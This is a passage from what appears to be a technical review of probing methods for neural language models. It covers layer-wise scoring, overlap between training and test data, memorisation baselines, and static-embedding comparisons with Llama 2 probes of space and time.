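Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, questioned what it means to locate a linguistic property in a model. Researchers usually choose the layer where a probe performs best. But in a pipeline of separate programs, tagging happens where the tagger adds the tags, even if later programs keep them. The equivalent in a neural network would be the layer where the probe's performance improves most over the previous layer.

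They compared four scores, one for each combination of two baselines and two ways of using them. Acc(l_i) is the accuracy of a probe on layer i, and [l_i; l_0] is the vector from layer i concatenated with the one from layer zero.

| Baseline | Subtracted | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Layer zero | Acc(l_i) − Acc(l_0) | Acc([l_i; l_0]) − Acc(l_0) |
| Previous layer | Acc(l_i) − Acc(l_{i−1}) | Acc([l_i; l_{i−1}]) − Acc(l_{i−1}) |

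Both subtracted scores come from the same accuracy curve, but the score over layer zero is largest where accuracy is highest, while the score over the previous layer is largest where accuracy rises most. Suppose accuracy is 80% at layer zero and 90%, 93%, 94%, 94.5% and 93% at the next five layers. The fourth layer is the most accurate, 14.5 points above layer zero, but the first layer adds 10 of those points and the fourth adds only half a point.

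The conditional scores require extra probes, because an ordinary accuracy curve does not show how accurate a probe is when given two layers together. Conditioning on the previous layer counts the new information in a layer even when that layer has lost other information. It can also count the same information twice if one layer makes that information hard to read and the next makes it readable again. The cumulative probes of Tenney, Das and Pavlick largely avoid this double counting because they have access to every earlier layer.

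To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann converted the conditional gains over the previous layer into shares. They set negative gains to zero and divided each layer's gain by the total:

share_i = max(0, gain_i) / Σ_k max(0, gain_k).

If the gains in the example above were conditional ones, the first layer's share would be 10/14.5, or 69%.

### Words with their usual tag and words without it

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these scores to part of speech in seven languages: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. For each language, they used a separate 12-layer BERT and a sample of 1,000 annotated sentences. The probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units, and they averaged its accuracy over ten training runs.

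Kunz and Kuhlmann tested tokens that had the most frequent tag for their word form separately from tokens that had another tag. If "love" is usually a verb, for example, then "love" as a noun has an unusual tag. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag gets every token right in the first group and every token wrong in the second. Hewitt and colleagues had suggested that models might best represent unusual tags in the deeper layers, since conditional probing found more part-of-speech information there than earlier studies had. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore expected BERT to learn unusual tags in deeper layers than it learns usual tags.

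A second pair of tasks involved predicting the position of a word's head and of its head's head, relative to the word. In "old dogs chase cats", the head of "old" is "dogs", one word to the right, and the head's head is "chase", two words to the right. Predicting the more distant relation should require deeper layers. The table gives the layer where each score was highest, averaged over the seven models.

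| Score | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Head | Head's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over layer zero, subtracted | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Over layer zero, conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Over previous layer, subtracted | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Over previous layer, conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

By the usual measure (first row), accuracy on unusual tags peaked in a deeper layer than accuracy on usual ones in all seven languages, which seems to confirm the expectation about tags. Conditioning on layer zero reduced the average difference from 2.5 layers to 0.3, and unusual tags then peaked earlier in four of the seven languages. The remaining difference depends on the Turkish model, in which usual tags peaked at layer 3 and unusual ones at layer 11. Without Turkish, the averages would be 8.0 for usual tags and 7.0 for unusual ones.

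The order is reversed when each layer is compared with the one before it. The largest gain for unusual tags came at layer 1 in five languages and at layer 2 in Czech and Turkish. Layer 1 is the first layer at which BERT can use context. The next table shows how much of the total gain came from the early layers.

| Language | Usual tags, layer 1 | Unusual tags, layer 1 | Usual tags, layers 1–3 | Unusual tags, layers 1–3 |
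|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 37% | 19% | 87% | 70% |
| German | 0% | 34% | 47% | 75% |
| English | 31% | 46% | 83% | 75% |
| Finnish | 44% | 55% | 76% | 84% |
| Hebrew | 39% | 38% | 97% | 90% |
| Swedish | 13% | 52% | 58% | 89% |
| Turkish | 0% | 3% | 80% | 52% |
| Average | 24% | 35% | 76% | 77% |

On average, the first three layers provided about three quarters of the gain for both groups. Unusual tags led by 12 percentage points after one layer and 8 after two, but by less than 1 after three. It is therefore hard to argue that BERT handles unusual tags mainly in its late layers. Accuracy on them peaks in deeper layers, but the gains there are small compared with those from the first layers.

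The results are much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, that unusual tags come first. The averages after three layers are nearly equal, but the individual models differ widely. The share for unusual tags was 31 points higher than for usual tags in Swedish and 28 points lower in Turkish. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the results are not robust across models. They do not attribute the differences to the languages, because the seven BERTs also differ in their training data and some training details.

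The shares for usual tags are also easier to distort. Accuracy on these tags starts high, so the real gains are small, and setting negative gains to zero makes random variation look like progress. Suppose the true gain is zero in each of the last nine layers, and the measured gain in each has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With negative values set to zero, those layers would together contribute about 0.36 points on average. That is 15% of the total if the real gain was 2 points, but less than 2% if it was 20. There are fewer unusual tags, so their scores are noisier, which offsets some of this difference.

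The two groups do not cleanly separate the words that a layer-zero probe labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. In English, the probe labelled roughly 65% of the unusual tags correctly, whereas a lookup table would score zero. The position information in BERT's input layer might help, and a word's most common tag in 1,000 sentences may differ from the one that defined the groups. Papadimitriou and colleagues made a cleaner division for grammatical roles by selecting the nouns that their own baseline misclassified.

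The early shares fit the expected order better for heads and heads' heads. The first three layers provided 67% of the gain for heads and 61% for heads' heads, and heads had the larger share in five of the seven models. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features most useful for these tasks may be surprisingly shallow. Their conclusion agrees with the large early gains in the pipeline study and with the original edge probing study, where adding two neighbouring words on each side to the lexical baseline closed most of its gap to ELMo.

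### Word identity at different depths

Most of these results come from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, found too much emphasis on English, on BERT, and on easily tested properties such as part of speech. Li and Subramani's study was broader, covering 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, and six languages. Across these models, a word's base form became harder to decode in deeper layers, while its inflection remained decodable.

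When a layer loses information about word identity, its lead over layer zero can shrink even if it keeps its information about the sentence, as in RoBERTa's upper layers. This affects any comparison that subtracts the layer-zero score, and conditioning on layer zero corrects for it.

The peaks that Kunz and Kuhlmann found fit this explanation. For usual tags, which the word alone predicts, conditioning on layer zero moved the average peak from layer 3.6 to 7.3. For unusual tags, where the word helps less, it moved the peak only from 6.1 to 7.6. The gradual loss of word identity across layers may therefore have caused much of the apparent difference in depth between the two groups. However, peak layers are unstable when a curve is nearly flat, and the conditional peaks for usual tags ranged from layer 3 in Turkish to layer 11 in Swedish.

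Fading word identity should affect a previous-layer baseline less, because the word is about as readable in one layer as in the next. Kunz and Kuhlmann did find that conditioning on the previous layer made little difference. It changed the early shares by an average of 5.6 percentage points for tags and 3.9 for heads, compared with average differences of 16.9 and 11.1 points between the two tasks in each pair. The cumulative probes in the pipeline study should also work well as word identity fades, since they can always give some weight to layer zero.

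A probe on a deep layer may classify both "dogs" and "cats" as plural even if it cannot distinguish the two words. But for most English words, a probe on layer zero could predict the same inflection, so probes on later layers would probably improve on it only slightly at any depth.

Information that a probe can read may also be hard to manipulate. Li and Subramani tested steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal vectors to change a property such as tense. Some models compress their middle layers strongly, so the vectors there vary along fewer independent directions. Steering was less effective in those layers, even though probe accuracy remained high. The representation of inflection also settled early in training, while that of word identity kept changing. The gap between a deep layer and layer zero could therefore depend on how long a model has trained.

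### A dip in the middle of newer models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a more complicated pattern than a steady decline. They tested ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Their probes had to identify the exact input token from its vector h at each layer. The probe first applies a linear transformation,

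z = Wh + b,

and then compares z with the model's own input vector for every token in the vocabulary, using the angle between them. The token with the most similar vector is the prediction.

This task is trivial at layer zero, because the probe can leave the vector unchanged. In later layers, the probe has to find a linear transformation that recovers the direction of the input vector. The test therefore approximately measures how well a linear probe can reconstruct layer zero from a deeper layer, and the subtraction method depends on that reconstruction.

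Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then became harder to read again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the final decline to the training objective, which shapes the last layers most strongly. When a model is trained to predict the next token, preserving the current one is less necessary in those layers.

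The recovery does not necessarily contradict Li and Subramani's results. Their probes identified base forms, so "walk" and "walked" counted as the same word, while the probes that showed the recovery had to distinguish them. The methods also differed, since a classifier trained on base forms does not have to use the model's input vectors. Some of Li and Subramani's 25 models could also recover partway even though the average declines broadly.

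If other models have the same dip, subtracting layer zero could make a grammatical property seem to disappear in the middle layers and then return. Word identity alone could produce this curve even if every layer contained the same information about the sentence. In that case, conditioning on layer zero would largely remove the dip. Any remaining dip would suggest that information about the sentence had also become harder to read.

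More than word identity seems to change in these layers. Rizwan and colleagues evaluated sentence vectors from each layer on standard tests of meaning, including text classification and retrieval. Performance on several of these tests also fell in an intermediate range of layers and recovered later, so the vectors that were worse for identifying words were not better for capturing meaning.

The vectors also did not become less sensitive to shared words. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but meant something else. The reversed sentences that Denning and colleagues used, such as "the author saved the lawyer", would be such distractors. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

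Failures were most common in about the same middle layers where token identity was hardest to read. They became less frequent in later layers but did not disappear. Even the embedding models, which were almost perfect when the distractor changed only a name, performed poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The similarity of two sentence vectors can evidently depend on shared words even in layers where a linear probe has difficulty identifying those words. A low token-identity score therefore does not rule out a lexical explanation for what a probe finds in that layer.

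## Words and spans that recur in training and test data

Word identity helps a probe only if the probe has learned which labels go with which words. Probes usually have, because researchers split annotated text by sentence, which leaves most test words also occurring in the training data. A probe that has learned that "dogs" is a noun can label "dogs" correctly in any test sentence, as long as the vector identifies the word. Static vectors identify words perfectly and contextual vectors do so fairly well, so repetition raises both the lexical baseline and the contextual score.

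In the invented corpus, eight of the ten test tokens are words that also occur in the training sentences. The most-frequent-label baseline labels seven test tokens correctly, and six of those are among these eight.

### Three rules for counting repeated items

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured repetition in 17 datasets covering ten tasks. An item in these datasets is the word, span or pair of spans that the probe has to label. They used three rules:

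- Exact recall counts a test item as solved if it also occurs in the training data and "has only one label".
- The frequency rule predicts an item's label from how often it had each label in training.
- The uniform rule picks a label at random, with equal probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of test items that each rule solved in eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Exact recall | Frequency | Uniform |
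|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 98.06 | 65.40 | 35.26 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.11 | 42.03 | 52.62 |
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 89.73 | 42.85 | 48.03 |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 62.17 | 12.50 | 51.81 |
| Dependency labels, English Web Treebank | 37.98 | 4.56 | 34.30 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32.07 | 6.98 | 26.76 |
| Entities, OntoNotes | 70.53 | 23.40 | 55.58 |
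| Relation classification | 3.35 | 0.11 | 3.30 |

Single words recur far more often than pairs of words, which recur more often than a predicate with a whole argument. Recurrence also depends on the amount of training data. The Penn Treebank has more than four times as many training items for dependency labels as the English Web Treebank, which probably explains much of the difference between their recurrence rates of 62% and 38%.

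### What exact recall counts

The part-of-speech figures cannot measure what the definition describes. Only about 45% of tokens, not 97%, should be words that had a single tag in training, based on Jurafsky and Martin's counts for the Wall Street Journal corpus.

The uniform rule leads to the same conclusion. It must be choosing among the labels that an item had in training, since a random choice from several dozen tags would almost never be right. If an item had only one label in training, the rule always picks that label, so it should solve everything that exact recall solves. But on OntoNotes it solves 35% of the tokens, while exact recall solves 98%.

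The numbers fit a looser rule, which counts an item as solved if it occurred in training with its correct label, even if it had other labels too. In the invented corpus, the strict rule counts five test tokens as solved, and the looser rule counts eight because it adds the three occurrences of "love", which was both a noun and a verb in training. The uniform rule gets 6.5 right on average.

Older work on tagging supports this reading. Exact recall leaves 2.89% of the Penn Treebank test tokens unsolved, which is close to the 2.9% of tokens that Brants, in *TnT*, found to be unknown words in test data from the same treebank. Moore (2015), in *An Improved Tag Dictionary for Faster Part-of-Speech Tagging*, found that only another 0.5% were known words with a tag they never had in training. These studies split the treebank differently, so the comparison can't establish whether exact recall required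 the label to match or only the word to occur in training.

The looser rule uses the correct answer to decide whether an item counts as solved, so a probe could not reach 98.06% accuracy by memorising words. The most-frequent-label baseline, which chooses labels without access to the correct answer, gets about 92% on Wall Street Journal text.

The choice of reading matters much less for semantic roles. The uniform rule is always right about items with one training label and right at most half the time about the others. Exact recall counts 32% of the role items as solved. If it follows the looser rule, items with a single training label account for 21 to 27 of those 32 percentage points.

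The frequency rule's results are also puzzling. It correctly labels 42% of the Penn Treebank tokens, less than half as many as the most-frequent-label baseline, and does worse than uniform guessing in 15 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra may have applied the rule only to items that had several labels in training, which would explain the low figures. Either way, these figures cannot be used in place of a most-frequent-label baseline.

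### Accuracy on the remaining items

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed every test item solved by exact recall and measured the accuracy of their probes on the rest. They used the top layers of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, along with randomly initialised versions of both. For tasks with two spans, the probe received the average of the two span vectors, so its input did not distinguish the head from the dependent.

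They reported each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy:

drop = 100 × (original accuracy − filtered accuracy) / original accuracy.

The table gives the results for BERT with an MLP probe. The original accuracies follow from the published drops and filtered accuracies.

| Dataset | Trained BERT, original → filtered | Drop | Random BERT, original → filtered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 97.3% → 83.0% | 14.8% | 79.9% → 28.0% | 65.0% |
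| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1% → 84.3% | 13.2% | 82.9% → 48.8% | 41.1% |
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 94.9% → 79.9% | 15.8% | 73.8% → 31.5% | 57.3% |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 93.1% → 86.9% | 6.8% | 65.2% → 44.1% | 32.3% |
| Dependency labels, English Web Treebank | 86.4% → 80.6% | 6.7% | 58.1% → 42.4% | 27.0% |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 84.6% → 80.3% | 5.2% | 59.8% → 51.1% | 14.6% |

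Filtering lowered accuracy more for the random encoders than for the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. On three of the other six, exact recall had solved less than 8% of the items, so filtering changed little. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random encoders depend more on memorised labels, and the results support this well.

They also argue that repeated items largely explain why earlier studies found such similar scores for trained and random encoders. Their own results are weaker evidence for that. Trained BERT was already 14 to 28 points ahead on these six datasets before filtering. On OntoNotes part of speech, filtering widens the gap from 17 to 55 points, but the relative error reduction falls from 87% to 76%. It also falls slightly on Penn Treebank dependency labels, from 80% to 76%, and on semantic roles, from 62% to 60%. Filtering widens the gap in points mainly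 by making the test harder for both encoders.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra further suggest that filtered data may make description length unnecessary as a measure. For a simple probe with p weights and n labelled items, the code length is approximately

−log P(labels | vectors) + (p/2) log n.

When n is large, only the second term of the code length is independent of the vectors, not the whole code length as they infer. The first term is the probe's total cross-entropy, which can differ between two encoders even when their accuracy is the same.

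### Word vectors on unfamiliar items

The study has no static embeddings and no layer-zero probe, and its random encoders are a weak substitute for either. On Penn Treebank part of speech, the probe on random BERT scored 82.9% before filtering, about nine points below a lookup table. After filtering, the random encoder is at a further disadvantage because its word vectors, unlike trained ones, do not place similar words near each other, so a new word is linked to the training data only through shared word pieces and neighbouring words.

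Earlier results give a rough idea of how well a lexical baseline would do on the filtered items. Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's input layer labelled 80.9% of dependencies correctly in text from the English Web Treebank. Suppose that it got every repeated pair right, which is the least favourable assumption for the new pairs. Its accuracy on the new pairs must then have been at least

(80.9 − 38.0) / 62.0 = 69%.

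The same calculation for semantic roles, where that probe scored 81.1%, gives at least 72%. Random BERT scored 42% and 51% on the filtered items, and trained BERT scored about 80% on both tasks. The probes and encoders differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that well over half of trained BERT's advantage over random BERT on these items could come from better word vectors alone.

Part-of-speech taggers can also score well on unfamiliar words without a sophisticated representation of the sentence. Brants's tagger, which uses word endings and the tags of neighbouring words, labelled 85.5% of unknown Penn Treebank words correctly. Trained BERT scored slightly lower, at 84.3%, on the filtered items, most of which are probably unknown words as well.

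### Coreference and the majority class

Class imbalance, like repetition, can let a classifier score well without using the sentence. In the OntoNotes coreference data, 78.33% of test pairs do not refer to the same thing, so the majority-class baseline reaches that accuracy by always predicting "no".

This affects how to read Voita and Titov's coreference accuracies of 89.9% for ELMo's input layer and 92.9% for the layer above it. If their data had a similar share of negative pairs, always answering "no" would score about 78%, the words themselves would add about 12 points, and context would add 3. An F1 score for the coreferent class is harder to inflate in this way, because always answering "no" scores zero and always answering "yes" scores about 36%.

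The imbalance also distorted the filtering experiment. With linear probes, coreference accuracy rose by 2.9% for trained BERT and 7.4% for random BERT after Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the repeated items. They attribute this to the large negative class. Coreferent pairs such as "he" and "his" may recur more often than other pairs, in which case filtering would have left an even larger share of negatives.

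When they resampled the data to balance the two classes, accuracy fell after filtering, as it had on most of the other tasks. With MLP probes, the drop was 19 percentage points larger for random BERT than for trained BERT, and 7 points larger for random RoBERTa than for trained RoBERTa. On the balanced data, trained BERT scored 85.9% and random BERT 73.1%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

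### Comparable words, seen and unseen

The words in ordinary test data that a probe has not seen in training are mostly rare, which makes them hard to compare fairly with the words it has seen. To make the two groups similar, Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, split the training sentences randomly into two halves and trained the probe on only one. "Seen" words occurred only in the half used for training, and "unseen" words only in the other half. Because the split was random, the two groups should have similar word frequencies and mixtures of tags. The difference in the probe's accuracy between the two groups measures memorisation.

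Rosa and colleagues applied this method to part-of-speech tags in Czech, using a Transformer trained to translate Czech into English. The probes received either the model's static word embeddings or its contextual output vectors. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits.

| Probe | Training sentences | Static, seen | Static, unseen | Contextual, seen | Contextual, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
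| Linear | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Linear | 1,000 | 97.0% | 82.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Linear | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| MLP | 50 | 98.5% | 76.6% | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| MLP | 1,000 | 97.7% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| MLP | 30,000 | 98.4% | 94.2% | 97.7% | 96.1% |

Memorisation raised accuracy by 4 to 24 points with static embeddings and by less than 5 points with contextual vectors. The effect disappeared only for the linear probe on contextual vectors with the largest training set. With static embeddings, the linear probe's accuracy on seen words fell from 98.5% to 93.5% as the training data grew, presumably because a small probe cannot memorise tens of thousands of words.

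Repetition inflates the lexical baseline more than the contextual score, which makes context look less useful. With an MLP and 1,000 training sentences, the static embeddings beat the contextual vectors by 0.9 points on seen words but trail them by 5.1 points on unseen words. A researcher who used the same setup and tested mostly seen words might conclude that context adds nothing.

However, the static embeddings also did well on words the probe had never seen. With 30,000 sentences and an MLP, they reached 94.2%, only 1.9 points below the contextual vectors. The probe cannot have memorised the tags of these words, so it must have learned patterns that similar words share. Excluding memorised words from a test therefore removes only part of a lexical baseline's accuracy.

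The method provides little evidence about common words. A word that occurs in n training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ of falling entirely into the unseen half, which is 50% for a word in one sentence but 0.1% for a word in ten. Words like "love" and "back", which are most often ambiguous without context, would almost never enter the comparison. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the method underrepresents common nouns and verbs. They consider rare words more informative, because a model is more likely to generalise about them than to treat each as a special case.

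### Training on usual cases and testing on unusual ones

Another way to stop a probe from relying on memorisation is to test it on familiar words with different labels. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, which they call an extrapolation split. For part of speech, they used the same division into usual and unusual tags as in their later study of BERT's layers, but trained the probe only on words with their usual tag, so the training data contained "love" with only one of its tags.

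They used BERT-base and 1,000 sentences each for training and testing from the English Web Treebank. To separate the effect of the easy training data from the difficulty of the test, they trained a control probe on all the examples and tested it on the same hard examples. Compared with ordinary training and testing, accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower for the control, depending on the layer, and 23 to 42 points lower for the extrapolation probe. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because halving the ordinary training set lowered accuracy by at most one point.

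The extrapolation probe did very badly on early layers and much better on higher ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that probes on early layers rely heavily on the particular word and that probes on later layers use more general information. The probe's success on later layers is strong evidence that it used more general information there, because every word in the training data had its usual tag and the probe could have fit that data by memorising words.

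A probe's failure is harder to interpret. A vector may contain the right information about the sentence, but the probe need not learn to use it if the word alone is enough to fit the training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann make the same point about negative results in general, though they think false positives are currently the bigger risk in probing.

For dependency labels, Kunz and Kuhlmann split the examples by the distance between the word and its head. Probes trained only on adjacent words reached at most 46% on pairs more than four positions apart. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training data raised the best result to 62%, compared with 85% for the control. They found no evidence under this split that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. But the mix of labels also changes with distance, so the probe may have seen too few examples of some labels to learn them, regardless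 of what BERT represents.

Splits by sentence length made much less difference. For part of speech, the extrapolation probe was never more than 3 points behind the control, because long sentences also contain many easy words. Kunz and Kuhlmann also defined hard examples as those on which other probes had the highest loss, but they point out that this is partly circular because it selects the examples that probes get wrong.

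### The cost of filtering

Filtering the test data leaves a sample of unusual words instead of ordinary text. *DeformAr* (2025) found that 38.92% of the word types in the test data of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognising names, never occur in training. Exact recall still solves 86.87% of the test tokens, because the unseen types are mostly rare. A test on the remaining 13% gives these rare words far more influence than they have in real text.

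The change is greatest for part of speech. Only about 4,100 of the 212,121 OntoNotes test tokens remain after filtering. Trained BERT mislabels 17% of them, but these mistakes make up only about 12% of its errors on the full test. The other errors are on tokens treated as solved under exact recall. In the invented corpus, the looser rule would remove all three occurrences of "love" and leave only "music" and "kind". Filtering therefore discards the words that most clearly require context, along with those that a probe can label from memory.

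For dependency labels and semantic roles, the remaining sets are much larger, with about 15,500 items from the English Web Treebank and 41,900 from OntoNotes, so they better test whether a probe can label new combinations of words. The filtered scores still cannot be compared with published scores for the full data, and they would change with the size of the training set, since a larger one leaves fewer new items.

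Reporting results for separate groups of words avoids most of these problems. Brants reported an accuracy of 97.0% for known words, 85.5% for unknown words and 96.7% overall, so readers could still compare the overall score with other work. A probing study could do the same and also split the known words by whether they have their usual label. Running the layer-zero probe on each group would then show whether context helps with ambiguous words, unfamiliar words or both.

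## Static vectors and word counts against probes of large language models

Lexical baselines also matter for properties that have little to do with grammar. Researchers have trained probes to predict locations, dates, emotions and toxicity from the vectors of large language models, and the words of a text are strong clues to all four.

### Maps and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only a large collection of superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 and took the vector of each name's last token. Four smaller datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

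Their probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A is the vector for one name, Y contains the true coordinates or years, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They measured success by R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Always predicting the average ȳ gives an R² of about 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. On names outside the training data, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for world places and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, depending on model size. Scores for New York City were much lower, at 0.22 to 0.36. MLP probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that modern language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model".

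They themselves raised the objection that Llama 2's vectors might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the labels and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would come from the probe rather than the model. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then used them to predict the coordinates of places in that country.

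Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes by proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when a place's country was missing from the probe's training data. For historical figures, it rose only from 0.129 to 0.133 when a century was missing. The probes put places in unseen countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

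### The same names as static vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) added a comparison with static embeddings. The first version, from March 2026, used ridge regression on GloVe and word2vec vectors and reported an R² of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and 0.48 to 0.52 for historical figures' birth years. The city scores look close to Llama 2's, but they come from only 272 cities, and Barenholtz acknowledged that choosing names the embeddings covered may have favoured easy cases.

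The October 2026 version drops the cities and uses the names, training split and metric from Gurnee and Tegmark. The vector for a name such as "Los Angeles" is the average of the vectors for its words.

| Vectors | R², world places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
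| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

On matched data the gap is much wider than the city scores suggested. Llama-2-7B leaves 71% less variance unexplained than fastText for location and 50% less for year of death. On random splits of the places, the median error with GloVe was 12 degrees of latitude (about 1,300 kilometres) and 34 of longitude, while with Llama-2-7B it was 3 degrees of latitude (about 330 kilometres) and 8 of longitude. The comparison slightly favours the static vectors, because it leaves out the 8% to 15% of places whose names contain no word in the embedding's vocabulary.

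Even so, an R² of 0.5 to 0.6 is high for vectors that contain no information about the sentence and come from methods that use no map data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. According to the paper, how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the same holds for words about time. The paper proves that word embeddings trained on such text arrange places on curved sheets and dates along curves, from which a linear probe can easily read coordinates, and it finds the same shapes in large language models.

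Barenholtz tried to identify which words provide the information. For a group of words, such as country names, Barenholtz found the directions along which their GloVe vectors vary most and removed these directions from the vector of every place. A new probe then predicted the coordinates from what remained.

For the 272 cities, removing the directions for six groups of words, including country names and climate words, lowered the R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.05. Removing the directions for climate words alone lowered the R² for a city's average temperature from 0.47 to −0.17.

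With 33,500 places, the effect nearly disappeared. Removing the country-name directions lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for random groups of similar words, and removing the climate directions lowered it by only 0.019. A probe trained on only a few hundred cities probably depended on the strongest clues, whereas one trained on thousands of places can use the same information from many other directions. Country names still matter more than other words, but the larger test doesn't support the earlier conclusion that a few recognisable groups of words contain most of the geographic information.

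### Coarse groups and finer positions

A probe can reach a high R² for year of death without much precision. Knowing only whether a person died before 500, between 500 and 1400 or after 1400 would give an R² of 0.80, slightly above the score of Llama-2-7B. Knowing the century would raise it to almost 1. Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe ordered people who died in the same century. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years was 0.05 for GloVe and word2vec, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and 0.12 for Llama-2-7B. Most of Llama's advantage therefore comes from predicting the right century.

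Barenholtz says the same of places, where Llama's main advantage is in choosing the right country. Within countries, the correlation was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But another test in the study suggests that Llama's vectors contain more detail than these figures imply. The test removed the part of each vector that the country alone could predict, then trained a new probe. The within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, presumably because the probe no longer had to fit the much larger differences between countries.

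Removing the part that static vectors could predict as well lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of similar size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Static vectors therefore contain some of Llama's information about positions within a country, but a linear map from them cannot account for most of it. The same procedure left the correlation for years within a century at 0.13, so the claim that Llama only sorts items into coarse groups fits dates better than places.

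Static vectors are at a disadvantage with names because the average vector for a name like "Paris Hilton" includes the vector for "Paris". Barenholtz addressed this with Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word, so two places called Paris have different vectors. Probes on these vectors predicted coordinates about as well as probes on Pythia-2.8B, and year of death about as well as probes on Llama-2-7B.

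This is a more demanding comparison than a lexical baseline, because the researcher has already worked out which place or person each name refers to, while Llama 2 receives only the name and has to combine its words. The result shows that fixed vectors learned from text can contain nearly all the information these probes extract, but not that Llama could produce that information from its input layer alone. Wikipedia2Vec also learns from Wikipedia, which the place list draws on, and it covers only 89% of the places and 63% of the people. The names it covers are better known and were easier for every kind of vector.

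In the hardest test, Barenholtz left an entire continent out of the training data, and R² fell below zero for all the vectors, including Llama's. For places in the Americas, the median error in longitude was between 142 and 153 degrees. A poor result is unsurprising, since the other continents contain few places so far west, but the probe should have been able to extrapolate if Llama's vectors contained a single linear scale of longitude. Leaving out a period of history was less damaging. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, though it fell below zero for GloVe and word2vec.

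Barenholtz's results undermine the original argument's inference from a high R² to a model of the world. A probe can reach a substantial R² on static vectors, which nobody would describe as a world model, so Llama's score has to be compared with theirs. The results do not undermine the finding that Llama's vectors contain the coordinates, or that the coordinates are more precise there than in static vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity follows location or date, and intervened on some of them to see whether the model uses them. A static baseline has no bearing on that evidence, as Barenholtz acknowledges.

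The dispute is partly about terminology. A reader who accepts that GloVe contains a rough map could conclude that language models have nothing but word associations, or that word associations are enough to build a map. The evidence on co-occurrence and distance favours the second description, in which the map is a consequence of the statistics. It is still unknown whether Llama 2 does anything with its map that a list of associations would not allow, and decoding accuracy alone cannot settle this.

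### From single words to whole texts

Barenholtz extended the comparison to sentences and stories by averaging the static vectors of all their words. One comparison was with a "pain axis" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported in 25 language models. The averaged vectors separated sentences about pain from matched control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, where chance is 0.5. On stories written to convey twelve emotions without naming them, they reached 0.84 to 0.88. The language models scored higher than the averaged vectors.

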